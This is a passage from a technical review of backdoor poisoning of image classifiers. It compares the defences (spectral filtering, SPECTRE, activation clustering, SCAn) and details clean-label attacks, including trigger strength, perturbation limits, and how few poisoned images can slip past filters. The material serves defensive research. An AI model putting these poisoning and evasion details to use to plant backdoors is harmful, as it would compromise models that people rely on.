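| The whole class, whitened with its own covariance | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the result the defender wants, because the trigger axis is now the top direction. The last row shows the risk of the obvious shortcut, whitening the class with its own covariance. That covariance includes the variance caused by the poison, so whitening cancels it along with the ordinary variation, and no direction stands out.

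The defender therefore needs the covariance of the clean images without knowing which images are clean. SPECTRE estimates it with a robust algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2017. The algorithm first pairs up the images and subtracts one image in each pair from the other, so the average cancels out. It then computes a covariance from these differences and looks for a quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would if the data were normally distributed with that covariance. If it finds one, it discards the points where the function's values are most extreme and starts again. When it finds none, it keeps the current covariance. It estimates the average by a similar process.

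This algorithm's guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² images, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is several billion images, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. SPECTRE therefore first projects the representations onto their top k directions, where k is at most about 100 in the experiments. Even 20 dimensions would require roughly 160,000 images, so the guarantee is no more likely to apply here than the original paper's lemma was.

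SPECTRE's performance depends heavily on the choice of k. If k is too small, the projection may leave out the direction that separates the poison. If k is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean images are far from normally distributed, which distorts the estimate. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in its worst case. With k fixed at 100, it removed 86.8% on average and 4.0% in its worst case.

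Hayase and colleagues choose k without knowing which images are poisoned. For each candidate value, they run the filter, compute the covariance of the images that remain, whiten the full class with it and measure how unusual the images look on average. They pick the k with the highest average, because if the filter has found the poison, the remaining images give a good estimate of the clean covariance and the poison stands out against it. Choosing k this way raised the average removal rate to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. The same calculation identifies the target class as the one with the highest average, which was correct in every experiment where the attack had succeeded more than a third of the time.

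The last step gives each image an outlier score. The original filter's score, the squared distance along the top direction, can still fail after whitening. In an attack with 500 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, it left 118 of them in the data. The poisoned images varied so much among themselves that the top direction was 35.7 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned averages. Using the squared length of the whitened vector as the score left only three. But when Hayase and colleagues divided 62 poisoned images among three different trigger pixels, the squared length left 22, while the original score left five.

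SPECTRE uses a compromise between these two scores, called *quantum entropy scoring*:

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) ).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, and I is the identity matrix. If the class were clean and the estimate perfect, Σ̃ would equal I, so Σ̃ − I measures the excess variance in each direction. Q gives more weight to directions with more excess, and α controls how much more. At α = 0 every direction counts equally and the score is the squared length divided by k, while at α = ∞ only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess. A direction with half the top direction's excess gets about 7 times that weight. In the two-axis example, the trigger axis gets 98% of the weight. This score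 left no poisoned images in the first of the two attacks just described and five in the second.

### What SPECTRE caught

Hayase and colleagues tested both filters on one-pixel triggers and faint stripes. They also borrowed a method for weakening the signature. The attacker divides the poisoned images into groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and applies all the pixels together at test time.

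| Trigger | Poisoned images | Success without a filter | Spectral filter: removed | Success afterwards | SPECTRE: removed | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
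| Stripes | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 91.6% | 123 | 0.0% |

The differences are large enough to be convincing even though Hayase and colleagues trained only one network on each poisoned dataset and retrained once for each filter. Smaller differences are less reliable. In the third row, for example, attack success rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after the spectral filter deleted only clean images. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the deletions, but these increased the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Chance variation between training runs seems at least as likely an explanation.

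On nine other pairs of classes, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison in every one-pixel attack, but it did much worse against some three-pixel attacks. It removed only one of 125 poisoned dog images labelled as cats, and the retrained network still classified 66.8% of marked dogs as cats. It removed none of 125 deer labelled as cars. It removed 374 of 500 aeroplanes labelled as trucks, but the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the poisoned and clean images before the layer the filter examines, so they differ little at that layer.

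### Does the covariance estimate have to be robust?

Hayase and colleagues tested whether SPECTRE needs the robust estimate, its most complicated part, by substituting the ordinary covariance and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Of 500 one-pixel poisoned images, the ordinary version removed 471 and the robust version removed all 500. The gap widened as the poison became scarcer or more varied. With 125 one-pixel images, the ordinary version removed 51 and the robust version 124. With 125 images divided between two striped patterns, the ordinary version removed none and the robust version 124. The ordinary covariance was nearly as good only against label-consistent attacks.

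Whitening with the ordinary covariance makes all the variances equal, but the method does not fail completely, because an image's length can still help identify poisoned images. However, the whitening limits how far the poison can stand out. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned images' average can be at most √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.4 units, from the class average, however far away it was before. This adds at most 19 to their average squared length. In 100 dimensions, normally distributed clean images have a squared length of about 100, give or take 14, so many poisoned images would be hard to tell apart from them.

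Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, also argue that the robust estimate is necessary. They describe whitening with the clean covariance as critical to the filter, and they give what they call the first theoretical justification for this kind of defence. Their theorem assumes that the clean and poisoned representations both follow normal distributions. It measures the gap Δ between the two averages after whitening, as ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)Δ‖, where Σ_c is the clean covariance. If

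ρ ≥ c √(log(1/ε) + ξ),

where ξ limits how widely the poisoned images spread compared with the clean ones and c is a constant, then filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε^m. The defender can have any power m, at the price of a larger c.

This improves on the lemma of Tran and colleagues in two ways. First, the required gap grows more slowly as the poison becomes rarer. When the poison rate falls from 10% to 1%, the lemma's gap grows by a factor of 3.2, while √log(1/ε) grows by a factor of 1.4. Second, the theorem compares the gap with the clean variation along the same line, not with the widest variation anywhere in the class. In the two-axis example, the lemma would require a gap of about 110 units because the background varies so much. Under the theorem, the background doesn't matter and the gap is six standard deviations, but we can't tell whether six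 is enough because the theorem's constant is unspecified.

The theorem's conditions are still far from those of the experiments. The theorem requires on the order of d²/ε³ samples, even more than the estimation algorithm alone requires. It also requires the poisoned images to vary less than the clean ones in every direction. That does not match the attack with 500 one-pixel images, where the poisoned images varied widely in many directions.

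### Activation clustering and SCAn

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), by Bryant Chen, Wilka Carvalho and colleagues, proposed a method that looks for separate groups instead of outliers along a line. The method, *activation clustering*, assumes that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned images the same label for different reasons. The network labels a clean image "bird" because it detects bird-like features, but it gives a poisoned aeroplane that label because it detects aeroplane features together with the trigger. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes the activations of the last hidden layer for each class, reduces their dimension and divides them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The researchers found k-means the best for speed and accuracy among the several methods they tried.

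The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means splits a class into two groups whether or not it is poisoned, so the defender needs another rule to decide whether either group is suspicious. It adds that clean and poisoned images do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Hayase and colleagues' results support this. They gave activation clustering an unrealistic advantage by specifying which of the two groups held more poison, but it still removed only 54 of 250 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger, and attack success afterwards was 90.4%.

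SCAn, which Di Tang, XiaoFeng Wang and colleagues presented in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), uses information from all the classes to decide whether one of them contains two groups. It models the representations with a multivariate normal distribution and uses the covariance matrix to separate the groups within a class. Unlike the other filters described here, SCAn needs some images the defender knows are clean. Tang, Wang and colleagues found that a clean set 1% as large as the training set could be enough, even against an attack with up to eight triggers. They tested SCAn only on image classification.

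### Four filters against the same attacks

These papers use different attacks and poison rates, so their results are hard to compare. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested all four filters under the same conditions. They used CIFAR-10 and a small ResNet with 20 layers, and planted 150 poisoned images, which is 3% of one class or 0.3% of the whole training set. They repeated each experiment three times and averaged the results. Their attacks included a label-consistent one and two adaptive ones of their own, but five were *dirty-label* attacks, in which the poisoned images carry the wrong label:

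- BadNets adds a small patch.
- Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image.
- ISSBA and Dynamic give each image a slightly different trigger.
- TaCT works only on images from one source class. The attacker also adds 150 correctly labelled images from other classes that carry the trigger, so that the network learns to ignore it there.

Each cell below gives the share of the poison that the filter removed, followed by attack success after retraining.

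| Attack | Success without a filter | Spectral filter | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 100.0% / 1.1% | 99.1% / 1.0% | 100.0% / 0.8% |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% / 58.6% | 0.0% / 87.8% | 0.0% / 87.8% | 96.4% / 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% / 1.1% | 0.0% / 95.3% | 91.8% / 0.9% | 100.0% / 1.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8% / 72.4% | 30.6% / 69.7% | 62.9% / 46.3% | 99.8% / 7.7% |
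| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% / 96.4% | 33.1% / 65.2% | 100.0% / 0.5% | 100.0% / 1.7% |

The spectral filter stopped the simple patch attack but left a working backdoor in three of the other four attacks. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in every attack. It also removed only about 0.2% of the clean images, compared with more than 4% for the spectral filter, which deletes 225 images from every class.

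These figures somewhat overstate how well the filters would work in practice. Random flips and shifts during training can change a filter's results considerably, so Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without them and reported whichever gave the better defence. A real defender would not know which to pick. The averages can also combine very different runs. One nearly perfect run and two complete failures would produce activation clustering's 33.1% against TaCT, and would also explain the 65.2% attack success.

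SPECTRE does not outperform the spectral filter on every dataset. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign photographs, SPECTRE removed all the BadNets poison but none of the poison from Blend, Dynamic or TaCT. The spectral filter removed 70.9%, 96.2% and 97.5% of the poison from those three attacks, although it also deleted 17.8% of the clean images. SPECTRE probably failed on them because it picked the wrong target class. It deletes images only from the class it identifies as the target, so a wrong choice leaves all the poison in place. The spectral filter avoids this problem because it removes images from every class.

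### When does removing poison remove the backdoor?

In the comparison, removing more of the poison did not always make an attack less successful. Against ISSBA, the spectral filter removed 63.5% of the poison, leaving about 55 images, and attack success fell to 1.1%. Against Dynamic, it removed 87.8%, leaving an average of 18 images, but the attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time. The Dynamic result deserves some caution because ordinary accuracy also fell to 86.1% in those runs, which suggests that at least one of them was unusual. TaCT shows the same problem without the drop in accuracy. About 56 of its images survived, almost exactly as many as in the ISSBA attack, and attack success barely changed.

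This is partly because a network needs more examples to learn some triggers than others. Qi and colleagues found that 50 Blend images alone gave an attack success rate of 69.7%, so it is not surprising that the backdoor still worked with the 69 left by the spectral filter. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, 62 images gave 74.4% success with a striped trigger but only 33.1% with a one-pixel trigger. The grey pixel on the aeroplanes needed more than 250 images to reach 90%, which helps explain why the 57 that escaped the first filter did no harm.

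A removal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the trigger. A defender cannot measure attack success and so has little choice but to try to remove almost all the poisoned examples.

Even a very good filter may not be enough if training never stops. Wang and colleagues studied *federated learning*, in which a central server trains a shared model on data that stays with many separate users. A filter can reject most of the malicious contributions in each round, but the few that get through accumulate, an effect they call *backdoor leakage*. Over 12,000 rounds with 3% of users malicious, attack success eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tested, including two versions of SPECTRE. An owner who filters a fixed dataset once and retrains from scratch is in a better position, as the harmless 57 aeroplanes show. For continuous training, Wang and colleagues add a second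 model to check any input that the main model assigns to the target class. They train this second model from scratch on filtered contributions and stop early, before it learns the backdoor. On handwritten characters with 15% of users malicious, this kept attack success at 0.7%, compared with 99.0% for SPECTRE alone.

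## How can a backdoor be planted with correctly labelled images?

Most of the attacks described so far use poisoned images with wrong labels, which anyone can spot by looking at the images, without examining learned representations. Turner and colleagues asked whether a backdoor attack needs wrong labels.

### How wrong labels give an attack away

The researchers began with a simple inspection test. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, such as an owner might get from a trusted source or check by hand, and ran it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 100 of which were poisoned. For each image they recorded the *loss*, which is high when the classifier gives a low probability to the image's label. A ship labelled "bird" should therefore have a high loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were visibly mislabelled. A random sample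 of 300 would contain 0.6 on average.

The test would make a poor filter because it leaves about 80 poisoned images in the data, and about 75 were enough to install the backdoor when Turner and colleagues reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. Most of the highest-ranked images are also clean, since a classifier trained on about a hundred images per class makes many mistakes. Still, an owner who finds twenty obviously mislabelled pictures, all with the same black-and-white square in one corner, will probably look for the rest.

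The MIT attack is designed to pass this kind of inspection rather than avoid it. Turner and colleagues concede in the earlier manuscript that a filter may flag their images as outliers, because no attacker can plan for every filter. They argue that ordinary datasets contain so many poor-quality images that an odd-looking picture with a plausible label is unlikely to alarm anyone. They did not test the attack against the spectral filter.

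### An earlier attack with correct labels

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had already poisoned networks with correctly labelled images, but only to change the answer on one particular test image. Their attack uses no trigger. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. They start from a photograph of a dog, b, and solve

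p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the learned representation of x in a network the attacker knows. The second term keeps p looking like the dog, and β sets how closely, so a person will label it "dog". The first term moves its representation next to that of the fish. When the victim trains on p, the boundary between the classes has to shift to put p on the dog side, and the fish tends to cross over with it.

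The attack worked every time when the victim kept a ready-made network and retrained only its last layer. One poisoned image was enough for each of 1,099 test photographs. The conditions favoured the attack because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit.

A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained every layer. Retraining changed the network's early layers so that the poisoned image's representation moved back to those of its own class, while the target's did not move. Shafahi and colleagues needed 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target, to reach a success rate of about 60%.

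The attack also depends on the exact target image. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced the attack and found that it worked only 7% of the time when they flipped the target image left to right. A backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger, so Turner, Tsipras and Mądry needed a different method.

### Why adding a trigger is not enough

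The obvious approach is to put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this with a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in one corner of each image. Even when they marked 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

The attack fails because training changes the network very little in response to images it already classifies correctly with high confidence. The usual loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. Each training step pushes up that label's score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.01 for an image whose label already has a probability of 99%, and 0.9, or ninety times as much, for one whose label has a probability of only 10%.

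When a trigger pattern is added to the corner of a correctly labelled bird image, the network soon learns to classify the image confidently from the bird's own features. After that, the image has almost no effect on the weights, so the link between trigger and label stays weak. An aeroplane with the same pattern but labelled "bird" keeps producing large corrections until the network learns the trigger.

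Later work found the same problem with other triggers. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) reports that ISSBA and WaNet, which warps the image slightly, were ineffective when restricted to correctly labelled photographs, even with 80% of the target class poisoned. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the same explanation for text, where the content of a correctly labelled example already fits its label.

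### Making the image harder to classify

Turner and colleagues altered the images to make them harder for the network to classify. If a network cannot easily tell that a picture shows a bird, the trigger becomes the easiest way to get the label right. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, attacks with a single poisoned image failed because retraining changed the network's features. A trigger gives the network a simpler way to fit the label. The alteration has to be small enough that a person still sees a bird, and only the training images need it. Once the victim has trained the network, the attacker adds the trigger to unaltered photographs.

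One way to alter the images is with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images from short vectors of numbers. The space of these vectors is called its *latent space*. Moving gradually from one vector to another can turn a picture of a frog into one of a horse through fairly natural intermediate images, whereas averaging the pixels of two photographs gives something like a double exposure.

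Let G(z) be the image that the GAN produces from the vector z. Given an image x₁ from the target class and an image x₂ from another class, the attacker first searches for the vectors that reproduce them most closely:

zᵢ = argmin_z ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂.

The attacker then produces a mixture and adds the trigger to it:

x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).

At τ = 0 this gives an approximate copy of x₁, and larger values of τ move the image toward the other class. (Both versions of the paper print τ and 1 − τ the other way round, which doesn't match their pictures or results.)

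The alternative is to alter the training images with adversarial perturbations, which attackers normally use against a finished network. The attacker trains a separate network with weights θ and solves

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ,

where L is the loss and y is the image's correct label. In words, the attacker looks for the image within a distance δ of the original on which their own network does worst. (The paper writes ε for this limit, but ε is the poison rate here.) The victim has not trained a network yet, so the attacker cannot compute the perturbation for it directly. The method relies on the fact that perturbations computed for one network often fool others.

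In the main experiments, δ is 300, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, would change each value by about 5.4, or 2% of the range. Turner and colleagues computed the perturbations on adversarially trained networks, which are trained to withstand small perturbations. When δ is large enough, perturbations that fool such a network tend to make the image look like another class, even to a person.

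### How well the attack works

Larger alterations made the attack more successful but the labels less plausible. With δ at 1,200, the distortion was obvious and images often appeared to change class. At 600, a few images seemed mislabelled, and at 300 they looked little different from the originals, even side by side. Turner and colleagues report in the earlier manuscript that 75 poisoned images gave more than 70% success on the aeroplane class at the two larger limits, while the unaltered baseline had almost none. Interpolation with τ below 0.2 did little better than the baseline, and images with τ above 0.2 were less plausible.

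They therefore chose δ = 300 and τ = 0.2 for the main comparison. With 75 perturbed images, 1.5% of the target class, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on half of the ten classes. Interpolation usually beat the baseline too, but by a smaller margin. Neither method noticeably affected ordinary test accuracy, which was 92% with data augmentation and 87% without.

The one exception was when they poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. Accuracy then fell by up to 10 percentage points, because the network relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every target-class image that lacked it. The target class makes up a tenth of the test set, so these errors account for the whole drop.

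The researchers themselves judged whether the labels looked right. At the chosen limits, they found every image they inspected consistent with its label. They also repeated the loss ranking on datasets with 300 of their own poisoned images. One perturbed image appeared among the 20 with the highest loss, but its label looked correct. The interpolated images were often heavily distorted, though none was clearly mislabelled. A test with inspectors who did not know about the attack would have been more convincing.

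### Hiding the trigger

A correctly labelled image of a bird with a black-and-white square in the corner could still look suspicious, so Turner and colleagues also made the trigger fainter. They added a fixed amount to the pixel values where the pattern is white and subtracted it where the pattern is black, instead of replacing the nine pixels. They tried amounts of 16, 32 and 64 on the dog class, as well as 255, which reproduces the full pattern. The fainter triggers failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300.

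An attacker can also use a faint trigger in training and a strong one later, as Chen and colleagues did with their sunglasses. Whenever the trigger of strength 16 succeeded more than 20% of the time, switching to the full pattern at test time raised success to nearly 100%.

Data augmentation was a more serious obstacle. Random flips move a corner trigger to the other side of the image, random crops can cut it off, and using both made the one-corner trigger almost useless. Turner and colleagues therefore put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a left-right flip leaves it unchanged. On the frog class, this trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time with 300 or more poisoned images. Without augmentation, the one-corner and four-corner triggers did about equally well, so the extra marked pixels do not explain the improvement.

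Data augmentation even made the four-corner attack more successful. Turner and colleagues conjecture that having to classify flipped and cropped images as well makes the task harder, so the network relies more on the trigger.

With faint four-corner triggers, perturbed images and data augmentation, the attack worked for most target classes once at least 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set, were poisoned. The standard attack, with wrong labels and a visible trigger, needed about a quarter as many. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) credits Turner, Tsipras and Mądry with the first clean-label backdoor attack. It reports that later clean-label attacks also generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often than attacks that can change the labels.

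### Attackers who know less

In the experiments so far, the attacker knows the victim's network design and has access to the same kind of data. Turner and colleagues also tested two attackers with fewer resources, using CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10. One attacker had no GAN and mixed the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image with those of a CINIC-10 image. This was less effective than GAN interpolation but better than the baseline.

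The other attacker computed perturbations on a VGG network trained on 50,000 CINIC-10 images, while the victim trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Perturbations tend to transfer less well between these two designs, so this was a fairly demanding test. The attack was less effective but still did much better than the baseline.

Both attackers still had images from all ten classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier clean-label backdoor attacks for depending on knowledge of the entire training set, and presents an attack that needs only representative examples of the target class. The VGG result suggests that the MIT attack can work with similar data instead of the victim's own, but an attacker who supplies images for only one class may find it hard to collect images of every class.

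An independent test was much less favourable. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the perturbation attack under conditions close to the original, with 500 poisoned images, and it succeeded 86% of the time over 100 trials. When they ran it in a standard benchmark, again with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and networks trained from scratch, it succeeded 1% of the time.

The benchmark limits the change to any pixel value, including changes from the trigger, to 8 out of 255, half the strength of the faintest trigger in the MIT experiments. It also trains with random crops and flips and allows only a single patch as the trigger, a combination that had already failed for the MIT group. The attack's collapse therefore probably has more to do with the trigger than with the idea of using hard images. Five of the six attacks in the benchmark succeeded less than 3% of the time. Even so, the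 original success rates are a poor guide to how well the attack would work under other conditions.

### Does the network really rely on the trigger?

To check their explanation, Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 poisoned images of cars during training. With the trigger present, the loss was similar to the loss on clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout. The other nine classes showed the same pattern.

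This is good evidence that the network classified these images by the trigger. If it had memorised each picture separately, removing nine pixels should have made little difference. The result also rules out the possibility that the network used the perturbation itself as a sign of the target class, because the loss was high even with the perturbation still present.

The experiment is less direct evidence that making the images harder caused this reliance. A more direct test would repeat the measurement on unaltered images that carry the trigger, but the paper compares the poisoned images only with the average for clean ones. The main support for the causal claim is that success rates rose with the size of the perturbation.

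### Why perturbation beats interpolation

Perturbation works much better than interpolation, although both make images harder to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because the images are hard for different reasons. An interpolated image is blurry and contains little evidence for any class, while a perturbed image contains evidence for a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh. The same is true in an attack at test time, when the trigger must override a clear photograph of something else.

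As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the network gives each image a score, positive for "dog" and negative for "cat". A clear dog scores +4 and a clear cat scores −4. The trigger adds a weight w to the score. The poisoned images are all labelled "dog", and training increases w only until each of them scores at least +1.

| Poisoned training image | Score without the trigger | Weight w after training | Clear cat with the trigger |
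|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered dog | +4 | 0 | −4 (cat) |
| Blurry interpolated dog | 0 | 1 | −3 (cat) |
| Perturbed dog | −4 | 5 | +1 (dog) |
| Cat with the wrong label | −4 | 5 | +1 (dog) |

The interpolated dog image forces the network to learn the trigger only weakly, so the features in a clear image of a cat easily outweigh it. The perturbed dog image has the same effect on training as a mislabelled cat, although a person sees a correctly labelled dog.

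Turner and colleagues tested this conjecture by adding random noise to dog images instead of perturbing them. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot made it fail, which they take as support for the conjecture. Light noise makes a dog harder to recognise but preserves many of its features, whereas heavy noise leaves so little of the picture that the model needs only a small weight on the trigger to classify the image.

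Another explanation fits the failure with heavy noise equally well. The noise appears only in poisoned images, which are all labelled "dog", so the network could learn to associate the noise itself with that label and largely ignore the trigger. The blur in interpolated images could have the same effect. Measuring the loss on noisy or interpolated images without the trigger would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper reports those measurements only for perturbed images.

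Turner and colleagues compared attacks that computed perturbations on adversarially trained networks with attacks that used ordinary ones. The results were similar at δ = 300 but very different at 600. They attribute the difference to large perturbations for adversarially trained networks resembling other classes. This visible resemblance therefore does not seem to matter much at 300, the limit used in the main attack. They note that a perturbation can also introduce features of a wrong class that people cannot see.

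### Images that are already hard

Some unaltered images are already hard to classify, such as a bird photographed from an unusual angle. They test the central idea more cleanly, because they do not share an artificial blur or noise that a network could learn instead of the trigger. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ranked the images of a CIFAR-10 class by how hard they were for a separately trained network to classify. They then added a striped trigger to 10% of the class, choosing from progressively harder images. The attack succeeded more often when the images were harder.

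That ranking requires data from every class, so they also developed one for an attacker who has only the target class. A ready-made network converts each image to a vector, and the image's score is

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ d(x, xᵢ),

where x₁, …, x_k are its k nearest neighbours in the class and d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are the ones least like the rest of the class. The table gives attack success with 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the target class. The last two columns differ in whether the ready-made network learned from labelled images.

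| Trigger | Images chosen at random | Hard images, network trained without labels | Hard images, network trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 30.8% | 86.2% | 90.0% |
| Blended picture | 28.9% | 44.6% | 47.7% |
| Stripes | 50.3% | 76.4% | 81.7% |

Choosing hard images helped with all three triggers, most of all with the patch, as expected from the MIT explanation, even though the images were not perturbed. Random selection also did far better than the MIT baseline. With 20% of the class marked at random, the patch attack reached a 78.3% success rate, while at 25% only one of the ten classes in the MIT experiment passed 50%. The two groups trained different networks, so neither result reliably shows how many images an attacker would need elsewhere.

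Other researchers now choose poisoned examples on the same principle. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists several measures of difficulty from earlier work, including the loss and how often a network starts misclassifying an image it had learned to classify. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks on malware detectors. These attacks add the trigger to harmless files that resemble malware.

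## Does the label-consistent attack escape spectral filtering?

The label-consistent attack can escape the original spectral filter, but only if the attacker uses few enough images. In one set of tests, the filter missed almost all the perturbed images when there were 125 of them, but caught them all when there were 250. SPECTRE, the stronger filter, removed all the poison whenever the attack had worked reasonably well.

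A correct label can hide a poisoned image from a person who compares pictures with their labels, but it gives no direct protection from a spectral filter, which uses labels only to sort images into classes. A picture of a bird can look ordinary to a person, yet the network's representation of it can lie far from those of other birds if the network classifies it by the trigger rather than by its wings and beak.

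### What the MIT papers tested

In both versions of their paper, Turner and colleagues tested the attack only against the loss ranking and the human inspection that followed it. The appendices cover weaker attackers, other triggers and many sample images, but no filter based on learned representations. The 2019 version mentions such filters, including the one by Tran and colleagues, and says it is "unclear whether they are fully robust to adaptive adversaries". Turner and colleagues also expected that further work on hard-to-learn images would produce attacks that could bypass sophisticated filters. They did not try this, although Mądry co-wrote the papers on both the attack and the spectral filter.

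### What the mechanism suggests

The label-consistent attack should leave a strong signature, because the loss measurements indicate that the network relies heavily on the trigger, and Tran and colleagues attributed the signature to that kind of reliance.

Qi and colleagues describe another possible cause of separation. A network may fit the poisoned images with a shortcut that uses only the trigger, so that detecting the trigger and recognising birds become nearly unrelated tasks. Training then does little to make the network represent poisoned and clean images alike. This explanation doesn't depend on wrong labels either.

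A correctly labelled poisoned image may keep some of the features of its own class. An aeroplane labelled as a bird differs from the clean birds both because it carries the trigger and because it shows an aeroplane. If the trigger moves a representation by 8 units, and showing an aeroplane moves it by 6 units in a perpendicular direction, the mislabelled aeroplane is 10 units from the average bird, while a correctly labelled bird with the trigger is only 8 units away. The variance that poison adds to a class grows with the square of this distance, so the correctly labelled poison would add 36% less.

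This second argument is most convincing for unaltered bird images, but an attacker can rarely plant a backdoor with those. For the attack to work, the attacker has to make the bird harder for the network to recognise, which removes much of the resemblance that might have hidden the image. The second argument is therefore weaker than the first for the perturbed images in the main MIT attack. The two are closer in strength for interpolated images, which the network can classify while relying only weakly on the trigger, so these images might leave a fainter signature.

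### How many images it takes to be caught

Hayase and colleagues tested all of these versions when they evaluated SPECTRE. They ran the MIT group's published code on CIFAR-10, with deer as the target class and a black-and-white patch in each corner as the trigger. Some images had perturbations that were limited in total size, as in the main MIT attack, others had a limit on the change to each pixel value, and the rest came from GAN interpolation.

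| Poisoned images | Number | Success without a filter | Removed by spectral filter | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, limit on total change | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Perturbed, limit on each pixel value | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
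| | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| GAN interpolation | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

With 500 poisoned images, all three filters removed all the poison in every version. The spectral filter still caught every perturbed image when there were 250, but it missed 124 of 125. Hayase and colleagues don't report attack success after retraining for these tests, but the backdoor would very probably have survived, since 62 perturbed images were enough for 85.6% success.

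In these experiments, the label-consistent attack was easier to detect than one with obviously wrong labels. The spectral filter removed all 250 of the perturbed deer, which were correctly labelled, but only 103 of the 250 mislabelled trucks. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the triggers also differed in size. The patches on the deer cover 36 pixels, while the trigger on the trucks covers one.

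With 250 poisoned images, the spectral filter removed all the perturbed images but only 47 of the interpolated ones, as expected. With 125, the result was reversed, and the filter removed 28 interpolated images and at most one perturbed image. Random deletion would have removed about five, so 28 is more than chance would usually produce, possibly because the GAN's distortions make some of its images outliers even without the trigger. These are single training runs, so they don't settle whether interpolated poison generally leaves a weaker signature.

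### Was the poison mixed in with the clean images?

The results suggest that the spectral filter misses 125 perturbed images because they differ from clean deer in a direction it doesn't examine, rather than because the network represents them like clean deer. Hayase and colleagues ran SPECTRE without whitening, the step that cancels out the ordinary variation of the class, and it removed only one of the 125. With whitening, it removed all 125, even when it used the ordinary covariance, which had missed most of the 125 one-pixel images. The perturbed images were therefore quite distinct from the clean ones, but the clean images varied more in other directions.

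Whitening mattered much less for the 250 interpolated images. SPECTRE without whitening removed 246 of them, compared with 47 for the spectral filter, because SPECTRE's score uses several directions.

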